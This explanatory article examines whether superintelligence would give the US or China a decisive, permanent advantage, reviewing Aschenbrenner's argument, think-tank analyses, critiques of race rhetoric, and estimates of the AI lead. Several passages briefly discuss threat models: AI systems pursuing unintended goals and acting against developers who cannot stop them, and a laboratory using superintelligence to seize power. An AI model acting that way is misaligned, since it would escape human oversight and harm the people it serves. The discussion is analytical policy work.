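# Superintelligence and the Economic and Military Balance between the United States and China

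## What is the claim that superintelligence would decide the balance of power?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some strategists and AI researchers argue that the first country to build it would gain an economic and military lead that no other country could ever close. If they are right, the loser of the AI competition between the United States and China could lose its independence, whereas countries that came second in earlier contests over steel, semiconductors or fighter aircraft lost only money or influence. The argument has several steps, each of which can fail: a technical lead produces economic growth, growth and research produce military power, and that military power defeats nuclear deterrence.

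### The terms

AI is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. Developers train today's leading systems by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system's output fits a vast body of examples. Training and running an AI system both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes the optimism of many leaders in the frontier laboratories to scaling laws, the idea that performance rises at a predictable rate as models, datasets and compute grow.

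Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that tests AI systems, includes an early definition from a 1997 discussion of international security. It covered systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. AGI would give a state more of the skilled labour it already has, while superintelligence would provide a kind of labour that no state has ever had.

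The expected route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. Once a system can do an AI researcher's job, its owner can run many copies of it at once. The copies design a better system, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats faster.

The word has had a second meaning since September 2026. President Donald Trump said in July 2025 that he disliked anything "artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order that, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the systems that US law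 already classes as AI, so an official document on "SI" may concern ordinary software. The one-word "superintelligence" keeps its technical meaning, and a reader who confuses the two could mistake a government statement about today's AI industry for a claim that machines have already surpassed people.

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon* (2025), by the blogger sosanzma, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was concerned with how anyone could control a superintelligence, and he had in mind that the first team to build one would hold the advantage.

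An advantage is decisive only if the opponent has no way to offset it. A country with better fighter aircraft has an advantage, but not a decisive one, because its opponent can offset it with air defences, allies or a nuclear arsenal.

Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied Bostrom's argument about teams to countries. He opens "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, by asserting that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He contrasts it with stealth and hypersonic missiles. He grants that the United States would like to lead in those, but says it could fall behind in one or two such technologies and make up for the loss elsewhere. He thinks it could not make up for falling behind in superintelligence, because superintelligence would speed up work on every other technology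 too.

### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner wrote to persuade and did not number his steps. In order, they come to this:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and soon.
2. AI research speeds itself up, so that a small lead grows.
3. The leader's economy and weapons research accelerate far beyond its rivals'.
4. The resulting military advantage beats even nuclear forces.
5. The winner can make its position permanent.

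Aschenbrenner relies on the rest of his series to support the first premise; in this chapter he mentions a date of about 2027 for AGI, with a question mark after it. Segal is more guarded. He writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if scaling laws hold, but that it "is not a given", and that new breakthroughs may be necessary or bottlenecks may get in the way. Even if superintelligence arrived as late as 2045, whoever came second would face the same problem, provided that capability rose steeply just before it arrived.

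The second premise concerns that steepness, which determines how large a gap in capability a given lead produces. Suppose that AI capability doubles every *d* months and that the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader's systems are then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead gives a ratio of 64. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the gap in capability can become enormous while the follower stays exactly six months behind. If progress slows down again or reaches some ceiling, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the ratio shrinks back towards one, so the leader has to use its lead while the gap is wide.

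Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of "a couple years" would mean complete dominance. He is less certain about a lead of months, which he says could "plausibly" be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first claim could hold with a slower explosion, but it requires the leader to be years ahead. Aschenbrenner doubted that the United States would keep such a lead, because he thought China could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. The second claim fits a close race much better, but it depends almost entirely on how fast AI can improve AI.

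The third premise extends the argument from software to the physical world. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, making a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Once they have solved robotics, factories can run and multiply without human labour, and he thinks it plausible that economic growth would reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 20 percent a year becomes about six times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3 percent becomes about a third larger. He likens a lead of one to three years to the technological edge that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but replies that a decisive military advantage would not require any godlike invention.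 That addresses the limits of science better than it addresses the frictions, because a scientifically feasible weapon can still need years of testing, mining and construction.

The argument needs the fourth premise because of nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike can deter a richer and better-armed enemy, so a leader that was superior in everything else still could not dictate terms. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would likely enable its holder to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used. Without this premise, the argument leads only to a very strong country facing a weaker one that it dare not attack, which is roughly how nuclear powers of unequal size coexist today.

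The last premise concerns lock-in, a political or economic order that nobody inside or outside it can undo. Aschenbrenner is most concrete about lock-in within a country. He argues that past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a coup. A robotic army and police force that obeyed one leader would remove that check, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He says less about lock-in between states. He expects a limited window before the leading country has "irreversibly pulled away", and adds that rivals would have a strong motive to attack its computing clusters during that window. RAND, an American research organisation, has used an economic model to study the conditions under which economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on a rival's ability to compete.

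Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent, but the American victory he argues for carries the same risk. He hopes that the United States, once sure of winning, would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a regime against the spread of superintelligence. Yet he also writes that it will be hard for anyone to resist the temptation to crush opposition and impose a grand plan. His case for an American lead therefore depends on American institutions showing restraint, which none of the five premises establishes.

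The conclusion requires all five premises, so it is less probable than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 17 percent chance. The 70 percent figure is arbitrary, and 17 percent would still be alarming if a country's independence were at stake. But a strategist who finds every premise "pretty likely" can easily become far too confident in the conclusion. The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If the second fails, the follower catches up. If only the fifth fails, a country could achieve dominance and then lose it within a generation.

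Believing the whole chain can have consequences even if the chain is unsound. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND warn that an all-out race for AGI would pose serious national security risks for the United States. They attribute such a race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage".

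### From capability to power

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China would gain or lose power if AGI existed or were about to. His analysis, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), does not forecast whether AGI will arrive. In his view, neither country would achieve dominance just by building AGI. It would have to apply the technology to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do those tasks better or more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that could design warships, for example, would add little to a fleet if its chips and electricity cost more than the naval architects it replaced. Stokes adds that converting capability into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

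He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the competition. They overlap with Aschenbrenner's premises only in part.

Aschenbrenner and Stokes are closest on the first point, economic growth and productive capacity, though Stokes attaches conditions. The RAND model helps make those conditions precise because it tracks separate gaps between leader and follower in the quality of the technology, how intensively each economy deploys it, and hardware capacity. A country can lead in quality while trailing in deployment. If American laboratories had the best system but Chinese factories used a slightly worse one sooner and more widely, it would not be obvious which economy gained more. Aschenbrenner's picture of self-multiplying robot factories assumes that the leader in quality also leads in deployment.

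The second mechanism, influence over the global information environment, does not correspond to any of the five premises. It involves countries that build no frontier models. People who get their news, advice and schooling through an AI system may come to see the world partly as its makers wish, so a state whose systems spread widely could gain influence without using force. Stokes recommends that Washington limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI compatible with democracy, without needless constraints on their choices. A state could compete well for this influence with a second-best system if it was cheap and came with fewer conditions.

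The third mechanism is new military capabilities, and the general rule about conversion applies especially to them. An army has to buy a new weapon, test it, train people or machines to use it and fit it into its plans before an enemy finds a countermeasure. Stokes still expects the race to raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways, and he wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

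The fourth, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, can reduce the power of the AGI's owner. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and loss of control means that it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. Aschenbrenner also takes this danger seriously, but he treats it as a reason to want a longer lead, so that the leader can slow down at critical moments. Stokes counts it among the ways AGI changes the balance of power. A country that reached AGI first and then lost control of it could end up weaker than the country that came second, assuming the damage stayed within its own borders.

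The fifth mechanism covers downstream political effects. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact and prevent social breakdown, both in the United States and abroad. A government facing mass unemployment or a revolt against the technology might struggle to use its lead. A state can also clash with the firms that own the models. Segal describes how Anthropic, a leading American AI company, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were relying on its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal also raises the possibility that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to seize power for itself. Anyone who says that "the United States" would hold the advantage is assuming that such disputes have been settled in the state's favour.

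A defender of Aschenbrenner can fairly reply to much of this that Stokes writes about AGI, systems at roughly human level, while the five premises concern superintelligence. Finding valuable tasks, cutting costs and planning a rapid deployment are intellectual work, so a superintelligence might do that work too. The reply is strongest for software and cyberattacks, which can be used soon after they are designed. It is weaker for shipyards, power stations and missile interceptors, which take material and time to build however good the design, and it doesn't address the possibility that a population or a parliament refuses to cooperate. There is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two positions. Stokes calls his own method "informed speculation", and the phrase describes Aschenbrenner's chapter equally well, although the chapter's tone is far more certain.

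They also disagree about what it means to come second. Stokes describes four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and both have it. He allows that the phases may blur, because AGI might arrive gradually or go unnoticed outside the laboratory. There would then be no clear moment at which one country had won, and a government might not know whether it was ahead or behind. Stokes also advises the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. This advice makes sense only if the country in second place would still have time to use the technology.

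## Why is the rivalry called existential and not a trade dispute?

A trade dispute is a quarrel over tariffs, subsidies or access to markets. Both sides can gain from settling it, a government can compensate the people who lose, and a later government can reverse a bad result. The 2025 tariff fight between the United States and China fit this description. According to Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*, tariffs soared above 100 percent before Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in South Korea. China promised to buy more American soybeans, which helped farmers, and to suspend for a year its restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Both countries could still bargain for better terms later.

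People call the AI rivalry existential mainly because they think the loser could not recover if a lead in superintelligence became permanent dominance. Promises of compensation would be worth little, because the loser would have no way to make the winner keep paying. Both countries might still gain, for example from new medicines, but a strategist who expects the lead to bring dominance cares mostly about its size. For example, an American company's sale of advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory could profit both parties and still harm American security, if it cut the American lead from nine months to six and those three months would have been decisive.

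In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls American leadership in technologies such as stealth and hypersonic missiles "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary". A country with slower missiles can build fast ones some years later. He treats superintelligence differently because it would advance every other technology, and the only precedent he mentions is the arrival of the atomic bomb. This contrast also depends on the leader pulling away faster than others can copy it, because a technology can affect every industry without leaving late adopters permanently behind. Electricity changed nearly every industry, and countries that adopted it late still caught up.

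Someone can also take a position between the two, considering AI the most valuable industry of the century but still expecting the rivalry to follow the rules of trade. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory in AI from economic victory, which would be "more like racing to secure oil rather than building nuclear weapons". A country that loses a race for oil pays more and depends on others, but it can still buy oil.

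### Three meanings of "existential"

Writers on this subject use "existential" for three different outcomes, often without saying which.

One meaning of "existential" is the end of a state or of its political freedom. Such a loss is terrible but not always final. Poland, for example, vanished from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. A second meaning is a dictatorship that no revolt, war or change of leader could ever end. The third is human extinction, or a loss of control so complete that people no longer decide their own future.

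The right policy depends on what "existential" means. Being ahead offers protection if the danger is conquest or a permanent foreign dictatorship, because that danger comes from the rival. Loss of control is a danger from the technology itself, so a system built in California could be as deadly as one built in Beijing, and hurrying would leave less time to make either safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control as separate dangers of a race, and calls any analysis that ignores the last "drastically incomplete". The risk of losing control does not by itself settle the case for slowing down, since Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the leader has time to pause.

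Military writing also mixes the meanings of "existential." In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) urges officers to see competition over AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization" rather than an extension of existing arms races. He wants the "Free World" to win. Yet he opens with a fictional scenario in which winning the race to AGI protects nobody. An American and a Chinese AGI destroy each other in 2030 and throw humanity back to the seventeenth century, and neither side is sure who won.

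A strategist who uses "existential" for both conquest and extinction can easily treat them as equally bad. Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 40 to 20 percent but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 15 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if losing control is less than twice as bad as losing to China, because it lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 points and raises the chance of losing control by 10. People made a similar comparison during the Cold War with the slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Few voters who hear the race called existential would guess that it might mean accepting a higher risk of losing control of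 AI to reduce the risk of losing to China.

### The argument about permanent dictatorship

Aschenbrenner observes that no dictatorship has yet been permanent, but he fears lock-in because he expects obedient robot forces and surveillance to end this pattern. He also imagines lie detectors so accurate that no official could hide disloyalty. The Chinese Communist Party could then fully enforce its own version of the truth.

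He says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right. Free societies can experiment, compete and correct their errors, so one generation's mistakes do not bind later ones. A locked-in regime would make its mistakes permanent. On this view, even a fairly benevolent dictatorship would be a disaster, because nobody could find out where it was wrong and change it.

He admits that he does not know the intentions of China's leaders and that they might behave responsibly. But he cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan, and concludes that nobody should bet on the leaders' restraint. This is a reasonable way to argue under uncertainty when the possible harm is very large. It gives a reason for fear, but does not show that the technology would work as described.

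A government does not have to win the AI race to automate its police. If AI can make a dictatorship permanent at home, a system two years behind the best might be good enough. If the United States won and then offered China the non-interference Aschenbrenner hopes for, people outside China would be protected, but people inside it would still live under the kind of rule he describes. So the race can only decide whether such a regime spreads abroad, which would require an economic and military advantage as well as a loyal police force.

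The ruler's death is another difficulty, because robots that obey one man perfectly need a new master when he dies, and a struggle over the succession could begin that day. He could instead tell the machines to preserve a doctrine forever, but he would then have to trust them to interpret it as he meant it, which is the problem of misalignment again. Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. Fear of lock-in is therefore a reason to oppose any holder of superintelligence whom nobody can check.

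### High stakes without superintelligence

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by Bill Drexel, also calls for American superiority, but it treats superintelligence as theoretical. Drexel compares AI with nuclear weapons and space travel, which the philosopher Hannah Arendt thought had altered the human condition. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the ability to destroy itself, and spaceflight allowed it to leave the Earth. He calls such technologies Promethean, after the Greek myth in which Prometheus steals fire from the gods.

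Drexel expects AI to have comparable effects in four areas. It could automate killing in war, and it could give states new powers to watch and steer their citizens. It is speeding up genetics so much that parents or governments might select or redesign human traits. It could also cause catastrophes if engineers build it carelessly into biological laboratories, computer networks or the command of nuclear weapons. He rates the prospects for cooperation between Washington and Beijing as medium-low on catastrophic risks, low on war and genetics, and negligible on state power over citizens.

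Drexel infers from this that even rough equality would be dangerous, because two rivals that cannot agree on rules would each relax their standards to avoid falling behind. He therefore argues that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority" and use it to shape the world's norms. He also considers China's poor safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and concludes that spreading American AI may do more good than limited agreements on safety. Rendall and colleagues also fear catastrophe, but they recommend restraint. Drexel recommends winning because he thinks most of the danger comes from China's habits. His conclusion is hard to accept if American laboratories also lack a reliable way to control very capable systems.

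Drexel's history also fits poorly with the idea of a final victory. He writes that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived and that the contest settled into decades of stalemate. The first satellite and the moon landing brought prestige but no direct military or economic benefit. Norms about weapons or genetics can change again after a country loses the argument over them, although an inherited change to the human genome might be hard to undo. *Promethean Rivalry* makes a strong case that more than money is at stake, but it does not show that whichever country is ahead in ten years will stay ahead.

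The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, had already made a nuclear comparison in November 2024, when it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this was the Commission's top recommendation of 32, and that the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains" that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The last phrase describes something much closer to superintelligence than to an ordinary worker.

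The recommendation included no specific investment plan, and Congress was free to ignore it. Still, it put into an official document an idea that had mostly circulated among AI researchers. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration planned much regulation of AI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is better evidence that the race is urgent than that the winner's lead would be permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and the United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviets. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could do far more in four years than the bomb did, but that argument rests on his forecast of technical progress rather than on the historical case.

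### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Critics argue that much of this language came from companies that stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper on how the technology industry used the China race in its lobbying. Liu wrote the paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, and they trace American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

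American technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation and for military spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate after a scandal over its users' data that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. The data-labelling company Scale AI and the software company Palantir invoked China when they pressed for more military spending on AI. Scale received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full page in the Washington Post to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang also helped write the warning about accepting a double-digit risk of losing control.

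Other studies found similar patterns in public records. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what companies told the Trump administration when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also presented AI as a contest between nations. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked the freedom to develop AI with American values and that several senators then took up the idea. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that talk of an arms race since the mid-2010s has come mainly from actors motivated by industry interests, who use it to resist regulation.

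These records show that companies used the argument and that some of them prospered, but not how many contracts or laws it produced, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. Liu also describes how the same argument supported restrictions on chip exports under President Joe Biden and looser regulation at home under Trump. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Because the argument can justify almost any policy, it gives a government little help in choosing one.

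A company's self-interest is a reason to give its claims less weight and look for independent evidence, but it does not refute any of the five premises. Liu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". She also discloses that Transformer's main funder gave money to RAND and to another research centre whose people helped shape the Biden policy, so the critics have complicated connections too.

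The industry also has no single interest. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, lobbied for permission to sell more of them to China. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and Liu reports that it now manages more than 1.5 billion dollars, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. His decision to invest based on his forecast suggests he believes that AI will keep growing. But these investments pay off if the world buys more chips and electricity, whether or not any country gains a decisive advantage, so they are little evidence of whether he is right about such an advantage.

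Critics also argue that the United States may be the only country racing. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument, that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. Whether this criticism is right depends on what China is doing. Even if Beijing is not racing now, it might start if it came to believe that losing would be fatal.

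### What would it mean to lead?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody defines the lead that supposedly matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capability a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. An American company might have the best model for mathematics while Chinese firms had AI running in more factories, cars and hospitals. The best model in September might be second best in October. He argues that the important lead is a specific gap that changes what one country can do to the other, such as an ability to disable weapons through cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or repair.

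Bauschard is criticizing Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed in September 2026 that American companies slow down by no more than the length of their lead. Amodei said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while imagining it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI, and that if they avoided it they could dominate democracies militarily. These are two separate dangers, so his position is consistent. Bauschard's demand for a definition is harder to answer, because without one a government can't tell whether its lead is big enough for it to slow down, or whether a rival's new model is a mortal threat or just a good product.

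### Official words and chip sales

American officials often talk as though the outcome would be final. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". In November 2025, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*, he said that nobody "other than the United States" would get the most advanced chips. If he believed that coming second would end American independence, one would expect him to keep those chips out of every trade negotiation.

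Trump's administration has handled AI alongside ordinary commerce. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced both an extension of the tariff truce and an agreement on some kind of notification system for AI threats. In Shenzhen that November, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. His administration had tightened controls on chips in overseas data centres only days before. Yet Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and they did not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Asked about pressure within his administration for a harder line, Trump answered, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

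Having soybeans on the same agenda does little to show that the rivalry is a trade dispute. In 1972 the United States sold the Soviet Union huge quantities of grain and signed a nuclear arms treaty with it, and the nuclear danger was still not a trade matter. The Treasury's involvement is also weak evidence, because officials who negotiate over tariffs can also be the ones who want the strictest controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November restrictions, and Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

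Trump's remarks about Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, are stronger evidence. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would say "go ahead" to their sale in two or three years, provided newer chips had replaced them by then. His administration had already allowed sales of the older H200, which he called "semi-obsolete". During the Cold War, the United States sold grain to the Soviet Union but did not plan to sell it missile guidance systems once they were outdated.

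The remark is still consistent with believing that the lead is vital. If only the gap matters, selling old chips is harmless as long as the United States always has better ones. But a buyer with enough electricity can connect many older chips to do the work of fewer new ones, so the seller can preserve the gap only by also limiting how many it sells. The remark was an interview comment, not a decision. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a successor might make the choice, and Congress was meanwhile considering a ban on Blackwell sales as part of its annual defence bill.

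The most likely explanation is that the American government has no single view. Some officials and legislators treat chips as a matter of survival, while the president treats them as a valuable product and wants Americans to get the best versions first. Phenomenal World (2025) argued a year earlier that the old consensus, which put security above selling key technology to rivals, was breaking down as American firms looked for markets abroad. This commercial view makes the rivalry much more like competition for oil than a race to build the atomic bomb.

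This shows that the existential claim does not consistently govern American policy. It doesn't tell us whether the claim is true, since a president can overestimate or underestimate a danger. The dates make the inconsistency especially clear, because two or three years from November 2026 is late 2028 or late 2029, shortly after the year Aschenbrenner suggested for AGI. Someone who shared his forecast would expect every available chip to matter most then.

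## Who is ahead, and are both countries trying to build superintelligence?

At the end of 2026 the United States has far more compute and the most capable AI models, which most estimates put four to nine months ahead of China's. China generates more electricity, installs more industrial robots and educates more of the world's AI researchers. American companies and some Chinese ones openly aim to build superintelligence, but the evidence that China's government shares this aim is much weaker.

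### What each country has

Compute is the largest American advantage. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and cluster performance measures how much work large groups of them can do together. The gap is wider between the leading companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That estimate includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

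American AI companies also have far more money than Chinese ones. Stanford University's annual AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), up from the $109 billion that Segal gives for 2024. In January 2026, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models and also calls itself Z.ai, became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. It was then worth $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Private investment figures leave out state money, so they probably understate China's funding. Revenue doesn't have that problem, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

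China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says it adds more capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. The researcher Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this matters much at the frontier. Qian argues that Americans have more electricity per person, but this seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs spare power in one place, whatever the country's population. Qian's better argument is that power is useless without chips. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but China runs short of chips long before it runs short of power. If Chinese factories learned to make good AI chips in large numbers, the electricity would matter a great deal.

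China also trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, though many of them work in America. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at one in 2025. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's researchers now stay in China to work. Both can be true, because the research Qian cites covered only people who had left by 2019, and recent graduates may choose differently. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. DeepSeek, the best known of them, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

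The evidence on deployment is mixed. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so this figure reflects Chinese factory automation more than Chinese AI. Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they have passed 700 million downloads. A download is free and may never be used, but the total shows how widely developers outside China build on Chinese models.

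### Why estimates of the lead differ

The AI Index counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024, and its 2026 edition counts 50 American and 30 Chinese. These counts show that China has a broad industry, but the argument about superintelligence depends on how good China's best model is, which they don't measure.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American.

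A newer comparison by Epoch AI gives a lag of only four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. People often use this as a rough substitute for comparing China with America, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models. The drop from seven months to four therefore doesn't prove that China is catching up.

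The answer also depends on which skill is tested. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in tests of hacking ability, scoring as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A military planner may care more about that gap than about an average that includes school mathematics.

Newspapers usually prefer percentages, which make the gap look tiny. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 6 percent in June, 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. In October the state newspaper China Daily announced a gap of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap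 with US* (2026). Stanford's April figure was lower than both of these record lows, so each is a record only within its own series.

A percentage is also hard to interpret. The open-weight models Epoch measured trailed by an average of 8 points on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 158, or 5 percent. The same 8 points separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier, so a gap that sounds small can amount to most of a year of one company's progress. On a harder set of tests, the gap looks much larger. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28 percent lower. These scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which adds that Artificial Analysis had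 recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and The Cipher Brief both put the American lead at two to three months, down from a year or more. That is shorter than any gap Epoch found up to the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that the lag could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk also estimates about nine months, by adding two months to Epoch's average. It does so because Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate that outsiders can't check.

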